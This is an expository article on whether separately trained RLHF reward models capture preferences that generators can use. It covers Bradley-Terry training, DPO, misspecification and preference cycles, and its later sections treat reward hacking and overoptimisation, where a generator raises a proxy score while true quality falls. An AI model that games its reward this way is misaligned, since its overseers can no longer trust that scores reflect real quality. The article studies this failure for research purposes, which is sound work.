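# Whether separately trained reward models capture preferences that generators can use

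## How reward models are trained apart from generators, and what makes them usable

A reward model is a modified language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like that answer. Developers use this number to train or filter a second model that writes the answers, called the generator (or "policy" in the technical literature). This is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers first developed for simulated robots and Atari games and OpenAI later applied to summarising text and following instructions. RLHF is appealing largely for practical reasons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. A reward model trained on a limited number of these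 comparisons can then score answers that nobody has read.

The generator learns about the preference comparisons only through a single number, the reward model's score. A preference can therefore be lost if the reward model fails to learn it, or learns it in a form that the generator can learn little from.

### From comparisons to scores

Training a reward model starts with labellers comparing outputs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked labellers which of two summaries of the same Reddit post was better, and released 64,832 such comparisons. The summaries came from the current generator, its earlier version, the people who wrote the posts and various baselines. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, used about 33,000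 prompts and had labellers rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes 1.4 million comparisons in which annotators also marked how strongly they preferred their choice, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better/unsure".

To build the reward model, developers take a language model, remove the last layer, which predicts the next word fragment, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single score. They then need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and answers A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), it assumes

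P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Liu and colleagues use a real example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. One answer was "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so the user should check a current source. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a person would pick Ramaphosa 73% of the time. The loss on this pair is 0.31,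 and it would have been 1.31 if the person had picked Zuma. Each training step shifts the score difference in favor of the answer the person chose. The gradient on that difference is proportional to the probability the reward model gave to the other outcome, here 0.27.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so 101.2 and 100.2 give the same prediction as 1.2 and 0.2. Because both answers share a prompt, a reward model can add a different constant for every prompt without changing its loss. A score of 1.2 on one question therefore can't be compared with a score of 0.9 on another. The label also omits the reason for the choice. The preferred answer had the right name, but it was also longer and more cautious, so this pair is consistent with a preference for any of the three. Distinguishing them requires further comparisons in which those features vary separately.

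Raw scores look less orderly than the Bradley-Terry formula suggests. In *Why reward models are key for alignment*, an early 2024 post on the blog Interconnects, Nathan Lambert fed an off-the-shelf reward model a sentence one word at a time. The fragment "I love to walk the dog, what do you" scored 2.377, while the full question, which ends with "like?", scored 1.298. Under the formula, these scores would imply that people prefer the fragment about 75% of the time. Fragments are an unfair test because reward models normally train on whole answers, but a generator in training can also produce text unlike what the reward model was trained on.

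### Putting the scores to work

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the generator writes N answers to a prompt and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. This leaves the generator's weights unchanged but shifts the distribution of answers the user receives. Researchers measure that shift with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For best-of-N, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives it as ln N − (N − 1)/N. This is about 1.8 for 16 samples and about 5.9 for 1,000, so the distribution shifts slowly as N increases.

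Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The generator writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes a small update that favours answers scoring better than expected. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)),

where π is the generator in training, π_ref is the version it started from, y is an answer drawn from π, and β sets the price of moving away. Stiennon and colleagues give the penalty two jobs: it keeps the generator from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it stops the outputs from becoming too unlike those the reward model saw in training. The second matters because a generator that pushes too hard on an imperfect score eventually gets worse by the true standard, the effect that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) calls overoptimisation.

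This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Back to the South African president. With β at 0.5, a gap of one point multiplies the odds of the Ramaphosa answer over the Zuma answer by e², about 7. With β at 0.1 the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the formula brings out a difference between the two uses. Best-of-N depends only on which answer comes top. Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the gaps as well.

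### Four ways of being apart

"Separately trained" can mean several things, and the classic systems differ on them.

In standard RLHF, the reward model and the generator have different weights, and developers optimise each for its own objective. Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, describe the reward model, the generator and the final evaluation as numerically decoupled, in that practitioners assume progress on one carries over to the next but nothing in the procedure guarantees it.

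A reward model and its generator may also start from different models. Stiennon and colleagues started both from a supervised summariser and kept them the same size. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters for every generator, including one of 175 billion, partly to save computing power and partly because training the larger reward model could be unstable. Meta initialised its reward models from chat model checkpoints because, according to *Llama 2*, the scores may favour invented facts if the generator has information that the reward model lacks. In the example above, a reward model with no record of Ramaphosa's presidency would have to base its score on tone. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, ran PPO with 17 reward models and found that results dropped sharply when the reward model started from a different model than the generator, even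 when it scored well on their benchmark.

The outputs that labellers compare can come from the generator in training, which researchers call on-policy data, or from elsewhere, which they call off-policy data. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons involved answers from supervised models, with some from generators already tuned by PPO. Meta mixed in public datasets of other systems' answers and saw no harm from it.

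Finally, the reward model usually stays frozen during a training run while the generator changes, so data that was on-policy at the start becomes off-policy by the end. Meta addressed this by collecting new comparisons in weekly batches, using the latest chat models, before each new round of tuning.

### The contrast case: a generator that scores its own answers

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to drop the second model. If the formula for π* gives the best generator for any reward, one can solve it backwards for the reward:

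r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).

The awkward term Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss in terms of the generator alone, and direct preference optimisation, or DPO, minimises it on the preference pairs:

loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(chosen|x)/π_ref(chosen|x)] − β ln[π(rejected|x)/π_ref(rejected|x)]).

Any generator therefore defines a score for an answer, which is β times the log of the ratio between the answer's probability under the generator and its probability under the reference model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, call this an implicit reward model. An explicit reward model, the kind described so far, has an added output layer that computes the score from the language model's internal representation. To compare the two, researchers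 can train them from the same starting model, on the same data and with the same loss, so that they differ only in how they compute the score.

DPO removes the separate weights and separate starting models, but not the other two kinds of distance, because standard DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs that may have come from other systems. Rafailov and colleagues had this problem with public datasets whose source model was unavailable to them, so they first trained the reference model on the preferred answers to reduce the mismatch. If DPO and RLHF fail in the same way on the same stale data, having a separate reward model is probably not the cause.

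### Three tests of a usable reward model

A generator can learn from a reward model if the model ranks the generator's own outputs correctly, scores them far enough apart to provide a useful training signal, and remains accurate as training changes those outputs.

Reward models are usually measured by ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, with ties counting half. Accuracy depends heavily on which pairs are tested. Meta's helpfulness reward model ordered 80.7% of its test pairs correctly where annotators had called one answer significantly better, and 54.7% where they had called it negligibly better or were unsure. One generator's answers to the same prompt may well be more alike than answers from two different systems, so a benchmark built from many systems' outputs can overstate how well a reward model ranks a single generator's answers.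 Such a benchmark can still be informative. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from a single generator, and the results correlated at 0.87 with scores on their benchmark, whose answers came from 20 models and some human writers. The relation was much weaker under PPO, and they conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF.

Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are. A reward model could rank sixteen answers perfectly while scoring them all between 0.500 and 0.501. Best-of-N would work just as well, since it only needs the best answer to score highest. Reinforcement learning would barely change the generator, because it learns from how far each score departs from the average, and the KL penalty would outweigh gains that small. Its progress depends on the reward variance over the outputs that a particular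 generator is likely to produce, so the same reward model can work well with one generator and fail with another.

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) reports that reward models become less accurate whenever prompts or answers move away from the training distribution. Their stated probabilities remained well calibrated on answers far from the training data but were overconfident on answers only a little way out. This overconfidence is more worrying than the loss of accuracy, because a gradually changing generator reaches that nearby region first. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap, agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from generators tuned with human feedback. Their reward models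 still agreed with labellers 62% of the time on the tuned generators' summaries, modestly above chance.

### Three kinds of limit

When a reward model fails one of these tests, the remedy depends on the cause. Stiennon and colleagues briefly suggested that theirs may have failed because it had limited capacity and was trained on few comparisons, from a narrow range of summaries.

A representational limit is a failure that would remain even with unlimited data and perfect training, because no setting of the model's weights can express the preference. For example, if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no single score per answer can reproduce all three choices. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) isolate this kind of limit by assuming infinite comparisons and exact optimisation, then analysing the error that remains when the true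 reward lies outside the set of functions the model can compute. The sign of such a limit is an error that persists when developers add comparisons or vary the training, and shrinks only when they change the model's form or features.

A reward model is limited by data when it could represent the preference but the comparisons don't determine it. Its accuracy on unseen pairs should then keep rising as more labels are added. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, and each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy. Each doubling of model size added about 1.8 points, so capacity also limited their accuracy. Meta's accuracy curves had not levelled off even with a far larger set of comparisons.

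When a reward model's accuracy plateaus, the cause is hard to identify because people disagree about which response is better. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and its reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy. This may be the highest accuracy possible, depending on how the disagreement is distributed. If it all falls on pairs that split labellers evenly, no model can beat roughly 73%. But if every pair splits labellers in the same proportion, the majority on each pair is about 84%, and a perfect reward model would reach that accuracy. The agreement rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so the reward models could be up to eleven points below the best possible accuracy.

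Developers can remove an engineering limit by changing the source of the data, the starting model, the scaling of the scores or the training procedure, without more labels or a new kind of model. For example, when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs of answers into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each answer appeared in several pairs. When they processed all the pairs from a prompt together, the overfitting stopped and accuracy on unseen pairs improved markedly. Someone who saw only the first result might have blamed the model or asked for more labels.

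When on-policy data (fresh comparisons of the generator's own outputs) restores a reward model's accuracy, the original failure could have come from poor coverage in the old data or from a model too simple to represent the whole preference. The recovery counts against the second explanation, since the model can evidently rank the new outputs, but doesn't rule it out. A model that is too simple could still fit the current outputs if it were retrained as the generator changed, just as a straight line can closely fit any short stretch of a curve. To tell the two explanations apart, one would train a single reward model on old and new outputs together and add data. If accuracy rises on both, the problem was coverage. If it keeps rising on one only by falling on the other, the model probably can't represent both at once.

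## Theory: what is lost by learning a reward first

In theory, learning a reward first can lose information about people's preferences but cannot add any. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make this point in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, using the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. It holds that no calculation on a dataset can increase what the data reveals about its source. Here the source is people's preferences, the dataset is their recorded comparisons, and the calculation is the fitting of a reward model. Sampling fresh answers from the generator doesn't restore lost information, because the reward model labels those answers instead of people. Yet in their experiments, as in earlier ones they cite, learning a reward first produced better generators than training on the comparisons directly.

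The inequality doesn't show whether learning a reward first loses more information than DPO does. It compares the reward model with the raw comparisons, but a generator trained by DPO is also computed from those comparisons, so the same limit applies to both. The inequality also leaves out what the reward model learned in its own pretraining. A reward model that started from a larger language model than the generator may recognise false claims that the generator can't, and that knowledge need not have come from the comparisons.

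### When both routes reach the same generator

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, fitting a generator directly to the comparisons by maximum likelihood gives the same generator as fitting a reward model to them and then running reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, which rewards the generator for keeping its answers varied. This version of the result leaves out the reference model, so a generator's score for an answer is its log probability, the sum of the log probabilities of its word fragments. The result assumes that the reward model can represent exactly the same scoring functions as the generator, and that every training step finds its exact optimum.

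The proof is short. Both fits minimise the same Bradley-Terry loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same function, and the reward model's score is

r(x, y) = ln π_direct(y|x),

where π_direct is the directly fitted generator. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus then seeks the generator whose probabilities are proportional to exp(r). Since exp(ln π_direct) is just π_direct, it ends up where direct training did.

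With a reference model, the same argument shows that RLHF and DPO produce the same generator if the network can represent the ideal one. In the South African example, reinforcement learning with β at 0.5 and a one-point lead in reward multiplied the odds of the Ramaphosa answer by e². If 73% of people prefer that answer, DPO minimises its loss when β times the log of the multiplier equals one, so the multiplier is again e².

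The equivalence holds for any number of comparisons and any choice of answers to compare, so sparse data harms RLHF and DPO equally. It also holds when people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which case both methods make the same mistake. Any difference between them must come from the failure of one of the equivalence's assumptions, and most of those assumptions fail in practice.

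A separately trained reward model often differs from its generator in size or starting point, as in the largest InstructGPT system, so the two can't represent the same functions. Training also stops well short of an exact optimum, often after a single pass over the data. The proof assumes for simplicity that there is only one optimum. Without that assumption, the equivalence holds only between the two sets of optimal solutions. A large network can fit the same comparisons with many scoring functions that give different scores to answers nobody compared, so two procedures may arrive at different ones.

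Exact optimisation is also fragile when answers nearly tie. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that a tiny error in the reward can then make the optimal generator jump from one answer to another. If two answers score 1.00 and 1.01, a generator that only maximises reward always gives the second, and an error of 0.02 could make it always give the first. An entropy term smooths out the jump. So does the KL penalty in this example, since with β at 0.5 a gap of 0.01 changes the odds by only 2%.

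Swamy and colleagues argue that the two-step route succeeds because it has less to learn. For some tasks, recognising a good answer is simpler than producing one, a difference known as the generation-verification gap. In their example of a maze, a reward model only has to learn that reaching the exit without crossing a wall beats everything else, while a generator trained directly needs comparisons that settle the best direction at every point. DPO also fits a reward, but has to express it through the probability of each next fragment, and that probability depends on how all the possible continuations would turn out.

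If training tends to find simple reward functions, the two-step route searches only among generators that are optimal for some simple reward, which is a much smaller set. Swamy and colleagues prove that, given some further assumptions, this route finds the maximum-likelihood generator within that set. But their theorem holds for any restricted set of rewards, so it doesn't show that real reward models are simple or that the restricted set contains a good generator. Those claims depend on experiments. The explanation also implies that the advantage should vanish with unlimited comparisons. If it is right, a separate reward model helps when comparisons are limited, because the smaller search matters more than the lost information.

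### When the reward model has the wrong form

Even when the two routes agree on a generator, it can be a poor one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that Bradley-Terry training converges to a scoring function that minimises the average KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and the predicted ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If some available scoring function reproduces all the true probabilities, the weights don't matter, and unlimited data recovers the true probability for every pair that people compare. If none does, training favours accuracy on common pairs at the expense of rare ones.

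Those weights depend on which pairs the generator tends to produce, so they change during RLHF. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) compares the reward model that best fits the starting generator's answers with the one that best fits the current generator's answers. When the reward model can't represent people's true reward, the two generally differ, and standard RLHF keeps using the old one. The paper concludes that standard RLHF may therefore miss the best generator even with unlimited labels and reinforcement learning. Statisticians call this covariate shift under misspecification, meaning that the inputs change while people's preferences stay the same, and the model's form can't fit both the old and new inputs.

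A small example shows the mechanism. Let each answer be a number x, which might stand for its length, and let its true utility be u(x) = x − x²/4. Utility rises from 0 at x = 0 to a maximum of 1 at x = 2 and returns to 0 at x = 4. Suppose the reward model can only compute r(x) = wx, so it can favour longer answers or shorter ones but can't have a best length. For answers a and b, the true difference is

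u(b) − u(a) = (b − a)(1 − (a + b)/4),

while the reward model's difference is w(b − a). The two match when w = 1 − (a + b)/4, which depends on where the pair lies.

| Answers compared | True utilities | People preferring the larger x | Best-fitting w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.75 | 68% | 0.75 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.75 and 0 | 32% | −0.75 |

More labels on 0 and 1 only make the estimate of w = 0.75 more precise. If half the pairs are at 0 and 1 and the other half are at 3 and 4, the fit gives w = 0, which predicts indifference everywhere and is wrong about every pair in the mixture.

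Suppose a generator is trained with the reward model that was trained only on the answers 0 and 1. Its outputs start out normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The formula for the optimal generator moves their centre to 0.5 + 0.75/β. If β is 0.5, the centre is 2, which is the best possible value. If β is 0.1, the centre is 8, where the true utility is −8. We can't tell from the comparisons which setting is safe, because none of them involves an answer above 1.

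Adding a squared term, r(x) = wx + vx², removes the representational limit, since w = 1 and v = −0.25 gives the true utility exactly. But the reward model now has a data limit, because pairs at 0 and 1 establish only that w + v = 0.75, which the old straight line also satisfies. Pairs at 3 and 4 remove this limit by adding a second equation, w + 7v = −0.75, and only the correct solution satisfies both. The same extra data made the straight-line model worse on its original pairs.

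Ackermann and colleagues' result therefore requires both a reward model that can't represent the true reward and a generator whose answers shift away from the ones compared. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so unlimited comparisons from the starting generator would cover every answer, and a reward model of the right form would learn the true reward everywhere. Real datasets are finite, so shift alone can cause errors. Even the straight line can guide a generator well if developers refit it often enough, because pairs centred on x = 2 give w = 0, and the flat score no longer moves the generator. Ackermann and colleagues approximate such refits by reweighting the old comparisons, though they note that this doesn't guarantee the best generator.

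Real reward models are much more flexible than a straight line. According to Liu and colleagues, one built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model computes its score from 4,096 features. Developers usually train these features together with their weights. The theorem doesn't establish how much misspecification remains in a large reward model, which is an empirical question.

### Preferences that no single score can express

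No scalar score can represent certain patterns of preference, however rich its features. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of raters prefer A to B (the ABC and CAB groups), two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, known as a Condorcet cycle.

A Bradley-Terry model turns a two-thirds preference into a score difference of ln 2, about 0.69. Going round the circle, the three differences should add up to 3 ln 2. But for any scores at all,

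(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that no scalar reward can fit this two-thirds pattern. If raters compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. The loss is then 0.693 per comparison, against 0.637 for a model that knows the true percentages, and no amount of data closes the gap. The gap exists even without distribution shift, because it comes from what a scalar reward can represent.

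*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the general condition that an exact Bradley-Terry score exists if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Preferences can violate this condition even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. If two-thirds prefer A to B and two-thirds prefer B to C, the model requires 80% to prefer A to C. If the real figure is 70%, no score fits exactly, although a score can still rank the answers correctly. Satisfying the condition is little evidence of quality, since a systematic preference for concise answers or familiar formats also satisfies it.

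Missing comparisons can hide a cycle. Suppose raters never compare A with C. The reward model then fits the other two pairs perfectly, ranking A above B and B above C. It predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only a third do. The low training loss would not reveal this error.

Training on equal scores doesn't change how often the generator gives each answer, though equal scores are arguably a fair summary of a three-way split in which each answer loses to another. If the generator began by giving A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, then in about 62% of comparisons people would prefer a generator that always gave C. The pooled score also doesn't show that there are three groups. A separate reward model for each group could rank the answers correctly for everyone.

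Recovering the groups afterwards may be impossible. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise comparisons alone can't identify the mix of preferences behind them, and that developers need rankings of at least three answers. For example, the two-thirds pattern would also appear if every rater had the cyclic tendency, which can happen when a different attribute dominates each comparison. InstructGPT's labellers ranked more than two answers at a time, but the training loss split each ranking into pairs.

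How much is lost depends on how common such cycles are. Dong and colleagues cite a result that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the pool of annotators grows, but one cycle among thousands of answers would do little harm. Their own lower bound on the loss depends on how often three randomly drawn answers form a cycle with clear majorities.

They also show that the excess loss splits exactly into two parts, one from answers that the features fail to distinguish and one from disagreements that no scalar can reconcile. Richer features shrink the first part but can enlarge the second by exposing more cycles. In their experiments, which included ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. In principle, though, extra features can't raise a reward model's lowest achievable total loss if it has unlimited data and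 an unrestricted final layer, because it can ignore them. The decomposition extends to DPO, so dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

Bradley-Terry training can also go wrong when a suitable score exists. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a construction by Ge and colleagues in which a linear reward could reproduce the majority's ranking of every pair, yet the fitted reward ranks one answer below another even though every rater prefers the first. The loss function causes this error. According to Dong and colleagues, later work showed that reweighting the loss can prevent it, so it is an engineering limit in the terms used here.

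Researchers usually respond to cyclic preferences by giving up scalar scores. A pairwise preference model reads two answers together and returns the probability that people prefer one to the other, so its outputs don't have to be transitive. Swamy and colleagues suggest such models for building better verifiers. But *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that the number of comparisons needed to rank K answers this way grows with K². An ordinary reward model needs 16 scores to rank 16 answers, while a pairwise model needs 120 judgements. For 1,000 answers, the pairwise model needs 499,500 judgements.

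The training objective also has to change, because no answer is best when preferences form a cycle. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes the common solution, Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two generators, each trained to produce the answer people prefer. At equilibrium, people prefer a rival's answers no more than half the time. In the three-group example, the equilibrium generator gives A, B and C a third of the time each, so a given user gets their favourite answer only a third of the time unless the system also learns which group they belong to.

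### How close a proxy has to be

Every limit described so far leaves some error in the learned reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask how much error a proxy reward can contain before a change to the generator can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. They call two rewards hackable if at least one generator scores higher than another under one reward but lower under the other, and unhackable otherwise.

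Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that pays 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms raises the proxy while lowering the true total. A proxy that pays only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. A proxy can therefore leave things out harmlessly, but only if what is missing never adds up to more than what remains.

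That proxy is safe only because the robot makes a definite choice about each room. Generators choose at random among answers, which makes the requirements for a safe proxy far stricter. Suppose three answers have true utilities of 0, 1 and 3, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, so its ranking accuracy is 100%. One generator gives the best answer 40% of the time and the worst 60% of the time, averaging 1.2 in true utility and 0.8 in proxy score. Another always gives the middle answer and averages 1 on both. Moving from the first generator to the second raises the proxy score but lowers the true utility.

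Skalse and colleagues prove that this is nearly unavoidable. If the set of possible generators leaves room for small changes in every direction, any two unhackable rewards must rank all the generators identically, unless one of the rewards is constant across them. This is because average reward is linear in how often the generator produces each output. Generators with equal average reward therefore lie on flat parallel surfaces, and unless the surfaces for the two rewards line up, some small change raises one average and lowers the other. The result still holds when considering only generators that already score well on the proxy, because that set also leaves room for small changes in every direction.

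For a generator answering a single prompt, a reward model is unhackable only if its scores match the true utilities exactly, apart from a shift and a change of scale. A Bradley-Terry model of the right form would achieve this with unlimited data if people chose as the formula assumes, but a real reward model won't. The theorem applies to any source of error, so a reward model might be hackable because it can't represent the true utilities, it had too few comparisons to learn from, or its training was flawed. Hacking doesn't require distribution shift, but distribution shift makes the errors larger and easier for the generator's training to reach.

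Finite sets of generators, such as a few finished generators a developer is choosing among, are less restrictive. Skalse and colleagues show that a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists for these sets, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a minor condition missing from the original statement. However, the theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and a reward model fitted to comparisons may not be one.

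Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and that developers should check the resulting generator before deployment instead of trusting its score. They also concede that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict. It counts a reversal of any size, however unlikely training is to encounter it, and it treats good behaviour the proxy undervalues as seriously as bad behaviour it overvalues. A proxy that meets the definition may therefore never lead to hacking in practice.

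*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. Under it, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward on the starting generator's behaviour, but fully optimising it yields a generator worse than the starting one. The reward model that scored three answers 0, 1 and 2 is not hackable in this sense, because its highest-scoring answer is also the best. The straight-line reward model trained on 0 and 1 is hackable, because optimising it without a KL penalty pushes outputs towards ever larger x, and true utility keeps falling past x = 2.

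## Experiments with simulated annotators: how far a reward model can be optimised

Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that almost any learned reward can mislead a generator, but does not show how much optimisation that takes. Measuring this requires the true reward of many outputs, and human labels for all of them would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a large reward model in place of people and defined its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a generator against the smaller models' scores, the proxy reward. Since the gold model can score any output, they could track both rewards throughout optimisation.

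### A large reward model in place of people

The gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. A generator wrote 100,000 pairs of answers to InstructGPT's prompts, and the answer with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons and held out the rest to measure the proxies' loss. They then optimised against each proxy using best-of-N and PPO, mostly with a 1.2-billion-parameter generator. They shifted the scores so that the starting generator averaged zero, and measured gold reward in standard deviations.

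The gold reward model is deliberately larger than the proxy. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which reused the design, the size gap imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. Scores on a single prompt are erratic, and the gold score on this one recovered with more samples, so the results below are averages over many prompts.

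### The two curves

On average, gold reward rises at first and then falls, while proxy reward keeps rising. To describe the shape, Gao and colleagues used d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and its starting point. The gain in gold reward fits

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects how quickly gold reward rises early on, and β how quickly the proxy stops being a good guide. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. Both coefficients depend on the proxy and the optimisation method, so α for best-of-N isn't comparable with α for reinforcement learning.

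The gain peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β times that distance, and returns to zero only at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance.

This example uses invented coefficients for best-of-N, α = 1 and β = 0.25. The table converts d into a number of samples using the best-of-N formula from the first section.

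| d | KL divergence | Answers sampled | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

With these numbers, a developer gains the most from the proxy by sampling 150 answers. Sampling 22,000 instead loses a quarter of that gain, and losing all of it would take more samples than anyone would pay for, so best-of-N is fairly safe. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each training step starts from the generator that the last step produced, and KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

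Gao and colleagues chose the form of their best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6). They then ran an experiment up to N = 60,000 (a divergence of about 10), and the earlier fit predicted the new results well. Their curve for reinforcement learning has weaker support, because its infinite slope at zero can't be right for very small divergences.

The horizontal axis needs a correction, because Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula for best-of-N gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence. If a generator has just two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69, but the formula gives 5.9 for 1,000 samples. The formula is accurate when every answer is so improbable that the samples contain no repeats, which is more plausible for a long essay than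 for a short answer. But the rise and fall doesn't depend on the formula, because correcting the axis would leave the peak in place.

KL divergence also does not allow a fair comparison between reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement, partly because some of its changes to the model affect neither reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two rewards but reached a higher peak gold reward.

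### Why gold reward falls

Random error in the proxy explains why gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward, but probably not why it falls. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with proxy score s, the average gold score is then

s · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the gold score and the proxy's noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score, so more optimisation still helps. For the gold score to fall, either the noise must follow a different distribution from the one assumed, or the proxy's errors must grow as optimisation changes the answers.

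Gao and colleagues think distribution shift is mainly responsible, and that β mostly measures it. Their example is a proxy that learns to favour longer answers without limit, like the straight-line reward model in the previous section. They had seen optimised generators write very long answers where people would want short ones. Their account of β is an interpretation of the curves, because the experiments didn't vary noise and distribution shift separately.

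### Proxy size, data and generator size

With the generator and the 90,000 comparisons held fixed, larger proxies gave higher gold peaks, and the coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of proxy size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep α the same for every proxy and let only β fall as proxy size increased. Small changes in β have a large effect. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 7.4 to about 20 and raises the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79.

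This may partly reflect a limit on what the small proxies can represent. But larger pretrained models also tend to learn more from the same comparisons, so a size effect measured at a single quantity of data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

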